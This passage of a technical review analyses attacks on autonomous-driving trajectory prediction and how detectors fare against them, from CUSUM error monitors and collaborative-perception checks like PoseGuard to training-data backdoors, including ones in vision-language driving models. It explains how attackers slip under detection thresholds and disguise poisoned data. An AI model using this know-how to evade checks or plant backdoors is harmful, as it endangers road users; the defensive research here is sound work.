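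The newer detector looks at pairs of successive errors, (ε_{t−1}, ε_t), so it can notice a change in the order of errors as well as in their size. It collects 50 errors and measures how far their pairs differ from normal ones with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For a function k that gives similar pairs a high value and dissimilar pairs a low one:

MMD² = average k within the block + average k within the normal data − 2 × average k between the two

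If both sets have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. The detector subtracts a small constant from the MMD of each block and adds the result to a running sum, as in CUSUM. It doesn't require a description of attacked errors, which is an advantage over a detector that requires g.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 and flagged 24 to 39% of normal inputs when it caught 95% of attacked ones. Its average delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the mode-aware version. But in a separate test with an unknown attack distribution, a simple CUSUM that assumed a fixed shift was just as fast, at 16.4 steps against 16.7.

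These delays are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. It makes a decision only at the end of each 50-step block, so an attack that begins at the start of a block can't trigger an alarm for 50 steps, or 25 seconds at two steps a second. But the reported delay of 17.5 steps should be a worst-case average over all starting points. A note on computation mentions a sliding window, so the tested program may have updated its result more often than the published algorithm does.

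### From steps to seconds

The delay formula shows how these detectors would behave at much lower false alarm rates. For FQA on ApolloScape, Guo and colleagues give a D_KL of 0.2026. In the bell-curve example, this would correspond to an attack raising the average error by only 0.64 standard deviations. At one false alarm per 1,000 steps, or about one every eight minutes at two steps a second, the delay is 6.91 / 0.2026 ≈ 34 steps, or 17 seconds.

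If an engineer allows only one false alarm per 1,000 hours (7.2 million steps), the threshold rises to 15.8 and the delay to about 78 steps, or 39 seconds. False alarms become 7,200 times rarer, while the delay only a little more than doubles. This tradeoff is a major strength of CUSUM, but it helps only if the delay is short to begin with.

The paper also gives a D_KL of 1.01 for what should be the same quantity, and one of 1.98 for GRIP++. Different units can't explain the conflict, because other pairs of figures in the same two tables differ by other ratios. The choice has a large effect on the result.

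| D_KL | One false alarm per 1,000 steps | One false alarm per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2026 (FQA) | 34 steps, 17 s | 78 steps, 39 s |
| 1.01 (FQA, second figure) | 7 steps, 3.4 s | 16 steps, 7.8 s |
| 1.98 (GRIP++) | 3.5 steps, 1.7 s | 8 steps, 4.0 s |

The measured average delay of 3 steps for GRIP++ fits the bottom row better than the top one, but single runs can take much longer. In the sample run where the attack began at step 490, the threshold was 7 and the alarm came 14 steps later, about four times the average that the bottom row implies.

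All these figures are approximate, because the formula becomes exact only as the false alarm rate approaches zero and can be well off when the delay is only a few steps. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. On ApolloScape, two successive forecasts share five of their six past positions and five of their six future ones, so their errors will tend to be large or small together. CUSUM then counts much of the same evidence twice, and false alarms will probably be more frequent than the formula implies.

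The formula also covers only one monitored vehicle, and a car in city traffic may have twenty around it. To keep the same total number of false alarms, the engineer has to make α twenty times smaller for each vehicle. This adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to the threshold, which delays detection by another 15 steps, or 7.4 seconds, at a D_KL of 0.2026.

A faster frame rate would shorten each step. At the 10 frames a second that Baidu's Apollo software uses, 34 steps would take 3.4 seconds. But positions a tenth of a second apart contain much of the same information, so each step would add less new evidence and the actual time saved would be smaller.

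### The wait for the true positions

CUSUM can use a prediction error only after the car has observed where the other vehicle went. The full ADE and the final displacement error (FDE) are available only at the end of the forecast period, which is three seconds on ApolloScape, five on NGSIM and six on nuScenes.

The papers hardly discuss the wait for the true future positions. Guo and colleagues define the error over the whole forecast but then treat it as something the car observes at step t. The 2025 paper by Guo and Su says the method needs no ground-truth labels and adds just one time step to the usual detection delay. The method needs no human labels, but it needs the true future positions. The 2026 paper by Guo and Su acknowledges that errors become available "as true trajectories are revealed", but the reported delays still seem to be counted from when the first attacked error enters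 the sum.

If so, the forecast horizon adds to the detection delay. On ApolloScape, the mode-aware detector's delay would rise from 8.2 steps to about 14, or 7.1 seconds after the first bad forecast, even if it is given the distribution of attacked errors. Without that distribution, the total would be 9.2 seconds. With nuScenes' longer forecasts, the totals would be 10.1 and 12.2 seconds.

A detector could avoid most of the wait by checking only the first predicted position, which takes one frame, or half a second, but an attack changes the start of a forecast least. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the attack multiplied GRIP++'s FDE on ApolloScape by 4.1 but its ADE by only 2.5, so the damage was greatest at the end of the forecast. If a false forecast curves sideways with constant acceleration and is 3 metres off after six frames, it is only 8 centimetres off after the first, an error that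 tracking noise can easily hide.

For bell-curve errors, D_KL is proportional to the square of the ratio of the shift to the normal spread. If that ratio is half as large for one-step errors as for full-forecast errors, the sum takes four times as many steps to reach the threshold. At one false alarm per 1,000 steps and a full-forecast D_KL of 1.98, one-step errors reveal an attack sooner only if their ratio is at least 64% of the full-forecast ratio. At a D_KL of 0.2026, it has to be at least 93%, because the wait for the full forecast period to pass is then a small part of the total delay.

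As a compromise, a detector could compare each new position with every earlier forecast for that moment. On ApolloScape, six forecasts made over the previous three seconds include a prediction for the current frame. The detector could use early errors immediately and give more weight to later ones as they arrive. All three papers use only full-horizon measures, so it is unclear how much time this would save.

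### An attack that lasts three seconds

In the false lane change from Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper, the attack lasted three seconds, but the self-driving car would have braked at 12 m/s² within the first second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop in 1.2 seconds, before the detector could calculate its first full error.

The false braking manoeuvre from the same paper worked just as fast. The attacker's unsteady speed made the forecast fall short by 2.99 metres on average, up from 0.22 metres without the attack. By frame 2, one second in, the predicted path was half its proper length and the planner decided to slow down.

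In the hidden lane change, the model recognised the manoeuvre at frame 7 instead of frame 2. The forecast made at frame 2 covers frames 3 to 8, so the car can't score it fully until frame 8, after the model has already corrected its prediction.

A short attack may also end before the sum reaches the threshold. Three seconds of false forecasts at two frames a second produce six attacked errors. With a D_KL of 0.2026, these add an average of 1.2 to the sum, far below the threshold of 6.9 that gives one false alarm per 1,000 steps. With a D_KL of 1.98, they add 11.9, which would normally be enough, but the alarm would come several seconds after the braking. Both D_KL values come from single-forecast attacks, so a sustained attack would probably add less.

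An autonomous car measures its forecast error against the positions it perceives, and false sensor data can corrupt those positions. If an attacker makes a phantom car follow the false forecast, the measured error stays small even though no car is there.

Error monitoring is better suited to problems that last longer or affect many vehicles at once. A falsified map, for example, could distort the forecasts for every car on a stretch of road. If five cars' errors provided equally strong, independent evidence, their sum would grow five times as fast, and the 34-step delay would fall to about 7 steps. A driven attack usually distorts the forecast for a single car, so the detector can add up only that car's errors.

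## Can sensors, maps or other vehicles contradict a manipulated input?

A detector based on prediction errors has to wait to see where a vehicle actually goes. If the car has a second measurement of the same vehicle, it can check the first one immediately and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than their normal errors would explain. The second measurement can come from another sensor or another vehicle, and a map can provide a similar check.

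A *consistency check* of this kind helps only against data manipulation attacks, because in a driven attack every source measures the same real movement.

### How large a difference is suspicious?

Two honest measurements never agree exactly. If their errors are independent and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose two sources each measure a car's sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation, σ, of 0.28 metres. A threshold of 3σ, or 0.85 metres, then flags about 0.3% of unmanipulated pairs of measurements. The check will almost certainly catch an attacker who shifts one measurement by two metres, but it will catch a half-metre shift only about 11% of the time. If both sources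 were twice as accurate, the threshold could drop to 0.42 metres, and the check would catch the half-metre shift about 70% of the time.

A patient attacker can therefore stay within the normal disagreement between sources and rely on the tracker and prediction model to enlarge the error. The attack on collaborative perception that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 works this way. (Two of its three authors also worked on the 2022 driven attack.)

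### A false position sent by radio

In the attacked systems, each vehicle turns its laser scan into a *feature map*, a grid over the road in which every cell contains numbers that a neural network computed from the laser points there. Vehicles share these maps instead of raw scans or boxes around detected objects. The receiving car combines the maps and looks for vehicles in the result. The attacker is a registered participant who sends an altered map. Digital signatures don't help, because the message does come from the vehicle that signed it.

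To make a real car appear half a metre to the left, the attacker's software first simulates the lidar points the car would produce at the false position and computes their features. These features alone often fail to shift the car's detected position, because uncompromised vehicles also send features for its true position, which outweigh the false ones. The software therefore multiplies the false features by 2 or 3 in the simulated data and by 1.2 in the real recordings. A small neural network then corrects the result. The whole process takes about 36 milliseconds, well under the 100 milliseconds between lidar frames.

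The attacker repeats this for three frames and plans the next shift after each frame. If the false shift grows from zero to half a metre over the three frames (0.3 seconds), the car seems to be moving sideways at about 1.7 m/s. A model that continues this motion for two seconds will place the car 3.3 metres to the side, almost a full lane away.

The tests gave similar results. When the attacker could calculate gradients through the victim's prediction model, the median forecast error was about 3 metres. The paper's headline figure of up to 10 metres is close to the attacker's optimisation target, a median of about 9 metres, but the altered feature maps did not reach that target.

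The attack was also less effective on real recordings. In simulated traffic, it brought the predicted path within three metres of the victim in 19 to 50% of cases, depending on the perception model and the attacker's knowledge. In V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by instrumented vehicles and roadside units, it did so in only 7 to 11% of cases.

### Why earlier checks miss half a metre

Zhang and colleagues tested five existing defences, including CAD, in which each vehicle records which visible parts of the road are empty. CAD raises an alarm if the vehicles' combined perception places a car on ground that one vehicle recorded as empty and the conflict covers more than about 2.7 m².

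This works well against a phantom car. One that is 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide on an empty road creates a conflict of about 7 m². If the attacker moves a real car of that size half a metre sideways, only a strip of 4 × 0.5 = 2 m² falls on empty ground. Moving it half a metre forward creates a conflict of just 0.9 m². The paper's appendix gives a lower threshold, 1.7 m², which the sideways shift would exceed if the checking vehicle could see the whole strip. But in the tests, CAD caught few of these attacks.

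ROBOSAC and MATE also work with bounding boxes. ROBOSAC combines data from different subsets of the vehicles until the results agree, and MATE keeps a trust score for each vehicle. Both match boxes that overlap, so they treat a slightly shifted car as the same car in the same place. In tests on single frames, neither caught more than 5% of attacks.

LUCIA compares each vehicle's whole feature map, instead of its boxes, with those of the other vehicles, and gives less weight to vehicles with lower trust scores. The attack changes about 50 of a map's roughly 140,000 cells, which is about the footprint of one car in cells 0.4 metres wide. (Another passage in the paper gives about 400 cells, still under 0.3% of the map.) On average, the attacker's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

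A large map can hide the change an attack makes. In an invented example, two unmanipulated maps of 140,000 cells differ by an average of 1 unit per cell, and an attack raises the difference in 50 cells to 10 units. The total difference rises from 140,000 to 140,450, or 0.3%, which ordinary variation between scenes would easily hide. If the detector adds up only the 400 cells around the car, the total rises from 400 to 850.

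The remaining defence, MADE, checks how the combined features change when it leaves out one vehicle. It also assesses the map as a whole and has the same weakness.

### How PoseGuard works

Zhang and colleagues designed their own detector, PoseGuard, to look at one object at a time. It has three stages:

1. It selects the objects that matter for safety, meaning those whose predicted paths come close to the car's planned path. One way to do this is to move each box by half a metre and see whether that could change the car's driving decision.
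2. For each selected object, it compares the box from the combined data with the box from the car's own sensors. If the two overlap enough and their centres are close enough, it accepts the object.
3. If they disagree, it cuts out the part of each vehicle's feature map around the object and adds up the differences between every pair of vehicles. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the value that 95% of normal cases stay below.

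The table shows the share of three-frame attacks that each detector caught at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

| Detector | What it compares | Simulated traffic | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Boxes with ground that vehicles see as empty | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | Whole feature maps | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | Combined features with and without one vehicle | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | Feature maps around one object | 58–84% | 49–53% |

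At this FPR, random alarms would catch 5% of attacks, so LUCIA and MADE did little better than guessing. They missed the attack because they measured properties of the data that didn't reveal it. PoseGuard did far better with the same shared data, which shows that the attack was statistically far from normal traffic. Even for the perception model on which PoseGuard did worst, the total variation distance between attacked and normal data in simulated traffic must be at least 0.58 − 0.05 = 0.53.

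The figures for real recordings are less certain because they come from only 45 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The 102 simulated cases are not fully independent because they come from 13 traffic scenarios.

These tests also used only PoseGuard's third stage, on the assumption that the first two had passed the object on to it, which is questionable for the second stage. If an attacker shifts the box of a 1.8-metre-wide car half a metre sideways, the true and false boxes share 1.3 metres of a combined width of 2.3 metres, an overlap of 57%. Researchers often count boxes as matching at an overlap of 50%. With that threshold and a similarly loose limit on the distance between centres, PoseGuard would accept the shifted car without examining its features. A stricter threshold would send more unmanipulated cars to the third stage, because normal measurement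 errors also move boxes.

Zhang and colleagues' account of the third stage is also contradictory. They write that PoseGuard first scales each vehicle's cut-out to the same overall length, but they attribute its success to the unusual size of the attacker's features, which β has multiplied by 2 or 3. If the attacker multiplies a whole cut-out by β, this scaling removes that factor. The tested program may have skipped the scaling, because the results section describes a comparison of raw features, which would preserve the difference in size.

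PoseGuard seems to detect the amplification much more than the shift. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on single frames without amplification or the correcting network, using shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. The table compares this simpler version with the full attack. An attack counted as successful if the detected box overlapped the attacker's target box by more than half.

| Data | Attack | Successful attacks | PoseGuard detection |
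|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Full | 75–94% | 96–99% |
| Simulated | Without amplification or correction | 42–68% | 9–15% |
| Real recordings | Full | 76% | 81% |
| Real recordings | Without amplification or correction | 58% | 9% |

On the real recordings, the simpler attack succeeded about three-quarters as often as the full one, and PoseGuard could barely detect it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and say that PoseGuard reduces the attack's success but does not guarantee protection. They did not report whether the simpler version still causes dangerous driving over several frames.

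Checking whether a vehicle's apparent acceleration is physically possible might help here, although none of the five existing defences does this. If a car driving straight suddenly appears to move sideways at 1.7 m/s, its apparent acceleration between lidar frames 0.1 s apart is about 17 m/s², more than tyres can produce. But tracking noise also produces large false accelerations at this frame rate, so the detector would need to filter out that noise well.

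### Driving with the false data

Vehicles in recorded traffic cannot react when the victim brakes, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack in the CARLA driving simulator. The victim shared feature maps with one other vehicle, the attacker.

In 12 runs, the attacker made a car in the next lane appear to move into the victim's lane. The victim braked on a clear road in 9 of them and lost an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

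In another 10 runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the victim's lane, and the attacker made it appear outside the lane. The victim braked late in 4 runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5 seconds, and in the worst case to 0.1 seconds. Two of the cases shown in the paper ended in collisions, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

In one failed attack, the false lane change happened far enough ahead that the planner didn't need to brake. In another, the attacker altered only every other frame, and the stopped vehicle reappeared in the lane in an unaltered one. On some roads where the attack had worked, the victim vehicle didn't brake when the researchers repeated the run. It drove at city-centre speeds in all the tests, so they don't show what would happen on a motorway.

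PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 87%. The paper gives no false positive rate for the simulator.

PoseGuard also depends on the car having its own view of the object. If the car's sensors show a neighbour clearly, it could ignore what others report about it. But vehicles share data mainly to detect what their own sensors cannot, such as a car behind a lorry, and there the second stage has no box from the car's own sensors to compare. With three or more vehicles, the one that disagrees with the rest may be the attacker, but with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

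### A detector trained on altered feature maps

A detector can also learn what a malicious feature map looks like. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts another vehicle's feature map from the car's own. The background that both vehicles see largely cancels out, and a neural network classifies what remains as honest or malicious. In training, the network groups honest examples around one centre and malicious ones around another, whereas Jiao and colleagues' contrastive detector groups only the normal examples.

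Hu and colleagues built a dataset of 42,200 labelled examples from simulated traffic, using five ways of altering the features. When attacks could change any feature value by up to 0.25, CP-Guard+ caught 97.4% of malicious maps, with a false positive rate of 0.09%. That rate probably means a single false alarm in about 1,170 honest maps, since nearly all the false positive rates in the paper are multiples of 1/1,170. The result is excellent, but one error is too few to measure such a low rate precisely.

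For attacks of size 0.10, CP-Guard+'s average true positive rate (TPR) fell to 82%. It still caught at least 99% of the attacks that an optimiser had refined over many steps, but only 57% of those made in a single step and 56% of those that added random noise. When Hu and colleagues left single-step attacks out of the training data, the detector caught 29% of them. These weaker attacks may also do less damage, but the detector was less reliable when an attack was both small and unfamiliar.

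The attacks in this dataset try to spoil as many detections as possible, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack moves one car. How well the defences work depends heavily on this difference. MADE and ROBOSAC were nearly useless against the half-metre shift, but both worked fairly well when Hu and colleagues tested them on this dataset. With one attacker and an attack size of 0.25, the perception system's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, fell from 80% to 25%. ROBOSAC raised it to 62%, MADE to 65% and CP-Guard+ to 72%.

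Zhang and colleagues mention CP-Guard+ as a defence that compares features in a similar way, but they didn't test it. Their argument that large maps hide small changes may not apply to CP-Guard+, because a trained network can learn to respond to an anomaly in a few cells. But it would need suitable examples, and its current training data contain no attacks that stealthily move a single car.

### Cardboard beside a parked car

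A car that shares no data can still receive false measurements from its own sensors. Lou and colleagues used cardboard to make a parked car seem to pull out, and tested several defences on 400 attacked scenes. Without a defence, the victim's planned path collided with the path falsely predicted for the parked car in 40% of the scenes.

Their own detector compares the parked car's apparent heading with its apparent speed. Under attack, the box moves by no more than about a metre, but its heading can reverse from one frame to the next. A car with wheelbase L, speed v and maximum steering angle θ can turn by at most

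Δh = v × Δt × tan(θ) / L

in a time Δt. Lou and colleagues set L to 2.5 metres and θ to 1 radian, so a car moving at 1 m/s can turn by about 18 degrees in half a second. The detector flags a scene if the heading changes faster than this in at least two frames. It caught 178 of the 400 attacks, or 44.5%. Replacing the suspicious positions and headings with ones from a vehicle model reduced the collision rate to 25%.

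Lou and colleagues report no FPR with these results, and it could be high. The permitted turn is proportional to speed, so it is zero for a car that the tracker correctly identifies as stationary. But a parked car's measured heading varies slightly between frames, so a street full of parked cars could set off many alarms unless the detector allows for this noise.

They also tested PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues designed in *That Person Moves Like A Car* to find objects with the wrong label. It checks whether an object's track suits its class, so it can flag a "pedestrian" whose box moves like a car's. It caught only 4 of the 400 attacks, which is unsurprising because the parked car keeps its correct label and appears to do something cars often do.

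Two other defences aimed to prevent the false forecast instead of detecting it. Training the prediction model on attacked examples reduced the collision rate only from 40% to 35%. Running the perception model five times with random parts switched off reduced it to 18%, the best result of any defence, because the attack relies on the cardboard causing very precise errors. This method takes much more computation, though.

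The original cardboard attack is strongest at one point on the road and fades as the victim passes it. In 2025, Yu, Han and colleagues extended it to work over several frames in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*. They calculated a harmful shift for each of five successive moments, then searched for places to put three small objects so that they would produce the whole sequence. The search favored positions that reproduced the location, heading and overall shape of the desired false track.

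In 50 nuScenes scenes, the new attack produced a collision rate of 64% at the chosen moment, compared with 42% for the older one. Averaged over four successive moments, the rates were 53% and 26%. The new attack still worked when the victim was up to a metre from its expected position.

Yu and colleagues included no defences in their main experiments. They suggest that filters may struggle to detect the attack because the predicted paths look smooth. This is weak evidence, since a prediction model trained on normal driving will usually produce smooth paths. A filter would examine the parked car's observed positions and headings, which might still jump. Lou and colleagues' heading check would have been an obvious defence to test, especially as the newer attack tries to control the heading in every frame.

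A camera is a more independent check. The cardboard adds laser reflections but does not move the parked car in the image, so a camera-based detector should still place the car at the roadside. Lou and colleagues expect that an attacker could add shapes and textures that mislead both sensors, but they did not test this combined attack or a comparison between camera and lidar.

### A painted car that seems to move

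The printed camouflage that Ju and colleagues designed misleads cameras, but a pattern on flat bodywork does not change the car's shape, so lidar should measure the car's position correctly. Radar would help less because it directly measures only speed towards or away from the sensor, and the false movement is largely sideways.

A car that relies on cameras alone could run two different detection models on the same images and compare their results. Ju and colleagues tested camouflage optimised for one model on two others, to see whether an attacker could succeed without knowing the victim's software. The camouflage mostly failed on the other models. In the third frame, a pattern designed for BEVDet shifted the vehicle's detected position by 0.68 metres for that model, but by only 0.01 metres for BEVDepth and 0.05 metres for FastBEV++.

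This limits an attacker, but a defender could use it by running two models that normally agree and checking whether they suddenly differ by more than 0.6 metres. How well this works would depend on how often camera models disagree by that much in normal traffic. An attacker who knew both models could also try to design a pattern that fools both. Ju and colleagues tested no defence, so this is only a suggestion based on their transfer results.

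They do name possible defences, including PercepGuard and PhySense. *PhySense* combines several kinds of reasoning about an object to find and correct wrong labels. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the system on datasets and in real driving, and report that it also resisted attackers who adapted to it. Those results don't carry over directly to the camouflage, which is designed to preserve the detected vehicle's size, heading and confidence score and doesn't require a wrong label. Only the position is false, and PercepGuard's 4 out of 400 shows how badly a check on labels can do in that situation.

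Defences aimed at tracking or sensor data may fit better. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues) reconstructs an object's parts from the image and matches them to the detector's and tracker's results, so a box that had drifted away from the vehicle's wheels and doors would stand out. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) looks for false sensor data that are inconsistent across space and time. Either method might detect the attacks it was built for but still miss an error of half a metre.

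### What a map adds

A map records where vehicles normally drive, so it can make some false forecasts implausible. In the 2022 tests, giving the prediction model a map reduced the average displacement error (ADE) under attack by 31%. *DTP-Attack* also succeeded least often against a model that used a map.

In these tests, the map went to the prediction model, not to a detector, so it raised no alarms. It gave the model information that favored keeping the forecast within a lane when the car's recent motion suggested otherwise. Unlike comparing sensors, this also helps against driven attacks, because the map limits the wrong forecast without having to contradict the real motion.

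Maps offer only partial protection because many harmful forecasts are plausible on a map, such as a car in the next lane changing lanes or a parked car pulling out. A detector could use the map to flag forecasts that cross a kerb or a central barrier, but not ordinary manoeuvres like these. A model that relied too heavily on the map would also be slow to detect a driver who really did leave the lane.

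The map may be false, as in the attack by Zheng and colleagues. A car can run a consistency check that compares the map with the lane markings and kerbs its sensors detect, and flags differences above a threshold. The threshold has to allow for roadworks and worn markings, which cause differences even when nobody has tampered with the map, so a small enough change to the map may pass this check, just as a half-metre shift passes CAD.

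## Can a hidden trigger in a trained model be found?

A *backdoor* is a fault in the prediction model itself, whereas consistency checks look for false data in what the car perceives. An attacker alters part of the training data so that the model learns to produce a chosen forecast whenever a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, appears. Without the trigger, the model's forecasts stay about as accurate as before, so ordinary tests may miss the backdoor. The attacker later reproduces the trigger by driving in that pattern near a car that uses the model. For example, one car brakes, and the model predicts that a different car will turn right.

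Developers often pay outside firms to label recorded traffic, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. Someone at such a firm could alter the data without breaking into the developer's computers.

### Triggers that look like ordinary driving

In 2023, Messaoud and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on Autobot, a prediction model trained on nuScenes. The triggers were meant to make the model predict that the target car would brake or, in some tests, curve to the right.

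| Trigger | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A car 25 metres ahead of or behind the target | Needed about 30% altered data; innocent cars can set it off |
| Temporal | A nearby car brakes, or slows, speeds up and slows again | Hard to learn; with braking and 30% altered data, normal ADE rose from 3.5 to over 5 metres |
| Behavioural | A second car copies another car's motion | Worked at 10%, but the attacker must coordinate two cars |
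| Composite | A car brakes at a set position near the target | Worked at 5% with one car |

The composite trigger required altering about 1,600 of 32,186 examples. When the trigger appeared, the average distance between the forecast and the target's true path (ADE) rose from 3.5 metres to 6.7 metres for the braking response and 4.6 metres for the curve. The trigger car could even be behind the target, where it should hardly affect what the target does. ADE on normal data rose by less than a metre, an increase that a developer with no clean model for comparison could easily overlook.

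The usual way of scoring forecasts can further hide a backdoor. Many models output several possible paths, and the standard score counts only the one closest to the path actually taken. If a model outputs five paths and the backdoor affects only the other four, the score does not change.

Checking the autonomous car's inputs would reveal little. The trigger car brakes steadily to a stop over two seconds, so the 2022 variance rule would not flag it. From 20 km/h, it slows at 2.8 m/s², as a driver might for a red light. The sensors measure this correctly, and the car whose path is wrongly predicted may also be driving normally.

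If normal drivers often produce the attacker's trigger, the false forecast will appear in ordinary testing, and the altered examples will conflict with normal ones in the training data. Messaoud and colleagues found that rare patterns worked best. The parts of a composite trigger are each common but rarely occur together, so a detector would have to consider the right combination of cars, positions and manoeuvres to notice it.

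### Training data before use

A defender who inspects the training data needs the full dataset and usually its maps, but no trained model. Messaoud and colleagues first looked for paths that leave the road. With the curve response, the share of off-road paths rose from 5% in clean data to 9% when 10% of the data were altered, and to about 17% when 30% were. With the braking response, the share stayed below 5%, because a car that brakes in its lane stays on the road.

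These figures imply that about 45% of the altered curves left the road. If 5% of the data were altered, roughly a third of all off-road paths would be the attacker's. A person who checked 12 off-road paths at random would then have a 99% chance of seeing at least one altered path. The attacker could avoid this by using only curves that stay on the road.

The researchers also tried hiding parts of the data during training so that the model would not learn the trigger. When 10% of the data was altered, removing three-quarters of the surrounding vehicles weakened the backdoor considerably, but when 30% was altered, the model still learned it. The developer would not find out from this method that anyone had altered the data.

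Their third method was clustering, which groups similar future paths so that a person can inspect a few from each group. If a fraction p of the paths in a group is altered, the chance that n random picks miss all the altered ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 50%, seven picks bring this chance below 1%. Messaoud and colleagues calculated that a person would need to inspect fewer than 200 paths in total, even with only 5% of the data altered.

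Clustering is unnecessary here, however. By the same formula, 90 random picks from the full set of 9,041 paths are enough, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 1%. In an April 2024 version, Messaoud and colleagues concluded that none of their three methods beat manual inspection of random samples. Their calculation for clustering also used the true share of altered paths in each group, which a defender would not know.

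All these numbers depend on a person recognising an altered example on sight. If the inspector recognised only one in five altered examples, they would need 459 picks instead of 90. Finding one altered example shows only that the dataset is contaminated, and the developer would still have to find the other 1,600 or discard the data.

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) designed an attack to defeat this kind of inspection. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, they hide the trigger by changing the road. During training, each example pushes the model's internal settings in some direction, called the gradient. The attacker works out which direction would teach the model the false forecast, then bends the lanes in some training scenes until those scenes push the same way. The quantity to minimise is

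A = 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g is the gradient from the training data and h is the gradient that serves the attacker. A is zero when the two point in the same direction. The trigger motion therefore doesn't have to appear openly in the training data. The attack also requires each altered path to stay on the road and follow the bent lane, so an off-road check finds nothing wrong.

The attack altered 5% of the data and worked on all six prediction models in the main tests, even though the attacker designed it on a different model from the victim's. It raised ADE by more than a metre on 74 to 91% of triggered scenes. For HiVT, one of the most accurate models, ADE rose only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres on normal scenes but reached 3.67 metres on triggered ones. For MMTransformer, ADE on normal scenes about doubled, from 0.70 to between 1.39 and 1.56 metres. A developer who knew how accurate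 that model should be would probably notice the increase.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested a defence that limits unusually large gradients during training and adds random noise to them. It reduced the attack's success rate on HiVT only from 91% to 89%. In a supplement, they also tried smoothing the training trajectories. Smoothing cut the success rate to 64% without the disguise, but the rate remained at 88% with it. Smoothing also raised the clean model's ADE from 0.66 to 0.78 metres.

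They then plotted a prediction model's internal features for clean and altered scenes and found no separate clusters. This is evidence against a common defence, described in the 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, in which developers use such features to find and filter out suspicious examples. But the plot reduces many dimensions to two, so groups that overlap in it may still be separable in the full data.

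Comparing scenes with a trusted map might work better. If the paper's coordinates are in metres, its settings bend a straight lane sideways by as much as 11.5 metres and back within 67 metres. A developer who knows where each scene was recorded could check whether the street bends like that. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not test this.

### The same problem in newer driving models

Researchers have since planted backdoors in models that plan the car's own driving. Chen, Feng and colleagues altered 10% of the training data for simulated driving agents. In one test, the agent suddenly turned left when two cars overtook it at the same time, one on each side. With their main training algorithm, the agent then failed to reach its destination in every run. Limiting gradients and adding noise did not help. Smoothing the training trajectories cut the failure rate to 21–31% when the planted response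 was sudden braking, but the rate stayed at 100% for the left turn.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which generates the next frames of a driving scene and passes its internal representation of the future to a planner. They edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of some training clips and left the next four frames unchanged, so the rider seemed to vanish. With 5% of clips altered, the model erased the rider and the planner kept going in 86% of triggered tests, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. The standard measure of image quality did not get worse.

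The edited clips show riders disappearing from an open road, which doesn't happen in real traffic. A developer could run an object tracker over the training videos and flag anything that vanishes without leaving the frame or passing behind something. This would produce false alarms, because trackers sometimes lose objects that are still there. Shuai and colleagues didn't test any detector. In their tests, the planner's decisions also didn't affect what happened next.

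Driving models that combine images and language are vulnerable too. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used graffiti and text in different languages as triggers, and reports an average success rate of 90% with only 2.5% of the data altered. At that share, a random sample would need 182 examples to have a 99% chance of including an altered one, compared with 90 if 5% of the data were altered.

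### The finished model before release

A company that buys a trained model can search it for a trigger even if it never sees the training data. For an image classifier, a scanner takes each possible label in turn and looks for a small change that makes the model give that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that label may be the attacker's target.

A trajectory prediction model has no list of labels, since its outputs are positions that can take any value. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, addressed this problem for models that estimate where a person is looking or how the head is turned. Their scanner, DRMGuard, needs access to the model's internals and a small set of clean images. It searches for a change to the images that minimises

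λ₁ × (variance of the outputs) + (average size of the change) + λ₂ × r

The first term is small if the change makes the model give nearly the same answer for every image, whatever that answer is, so the scan doesn't require guessing the attacker's target. The term r is how much the directions of the model's internal features vary with the change, divided by how much they vary without it. This ratio was below 0.1 for all the backdoors Du and colleagues examined. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

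DRMGuard beat four scanners adapted from image classification, but it would need changes to work on trajectory prediction. In Messaoud and colleagues' attack, the false braking forecast depends on the target's speed and path, so the outputs still vary when the trigger is present. A scanner might instead look for forecasts that all show the same manoeuvre, even if the exact paths differ.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers that consist of another agent's behaviour, which is closer to the driving problem. The defender needs a simulator and the ability to run the model, but doesn't need access to its internals or any clean data. The program builds a tree of possible action sequences for the other agent, spends more time on branches that make the tested model perform badly, and replays the worst sequences to confirm them. It found the trigger in over 99% of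 tests with simulated humanoid fighters. The other tests used wireless networks and Atari games.

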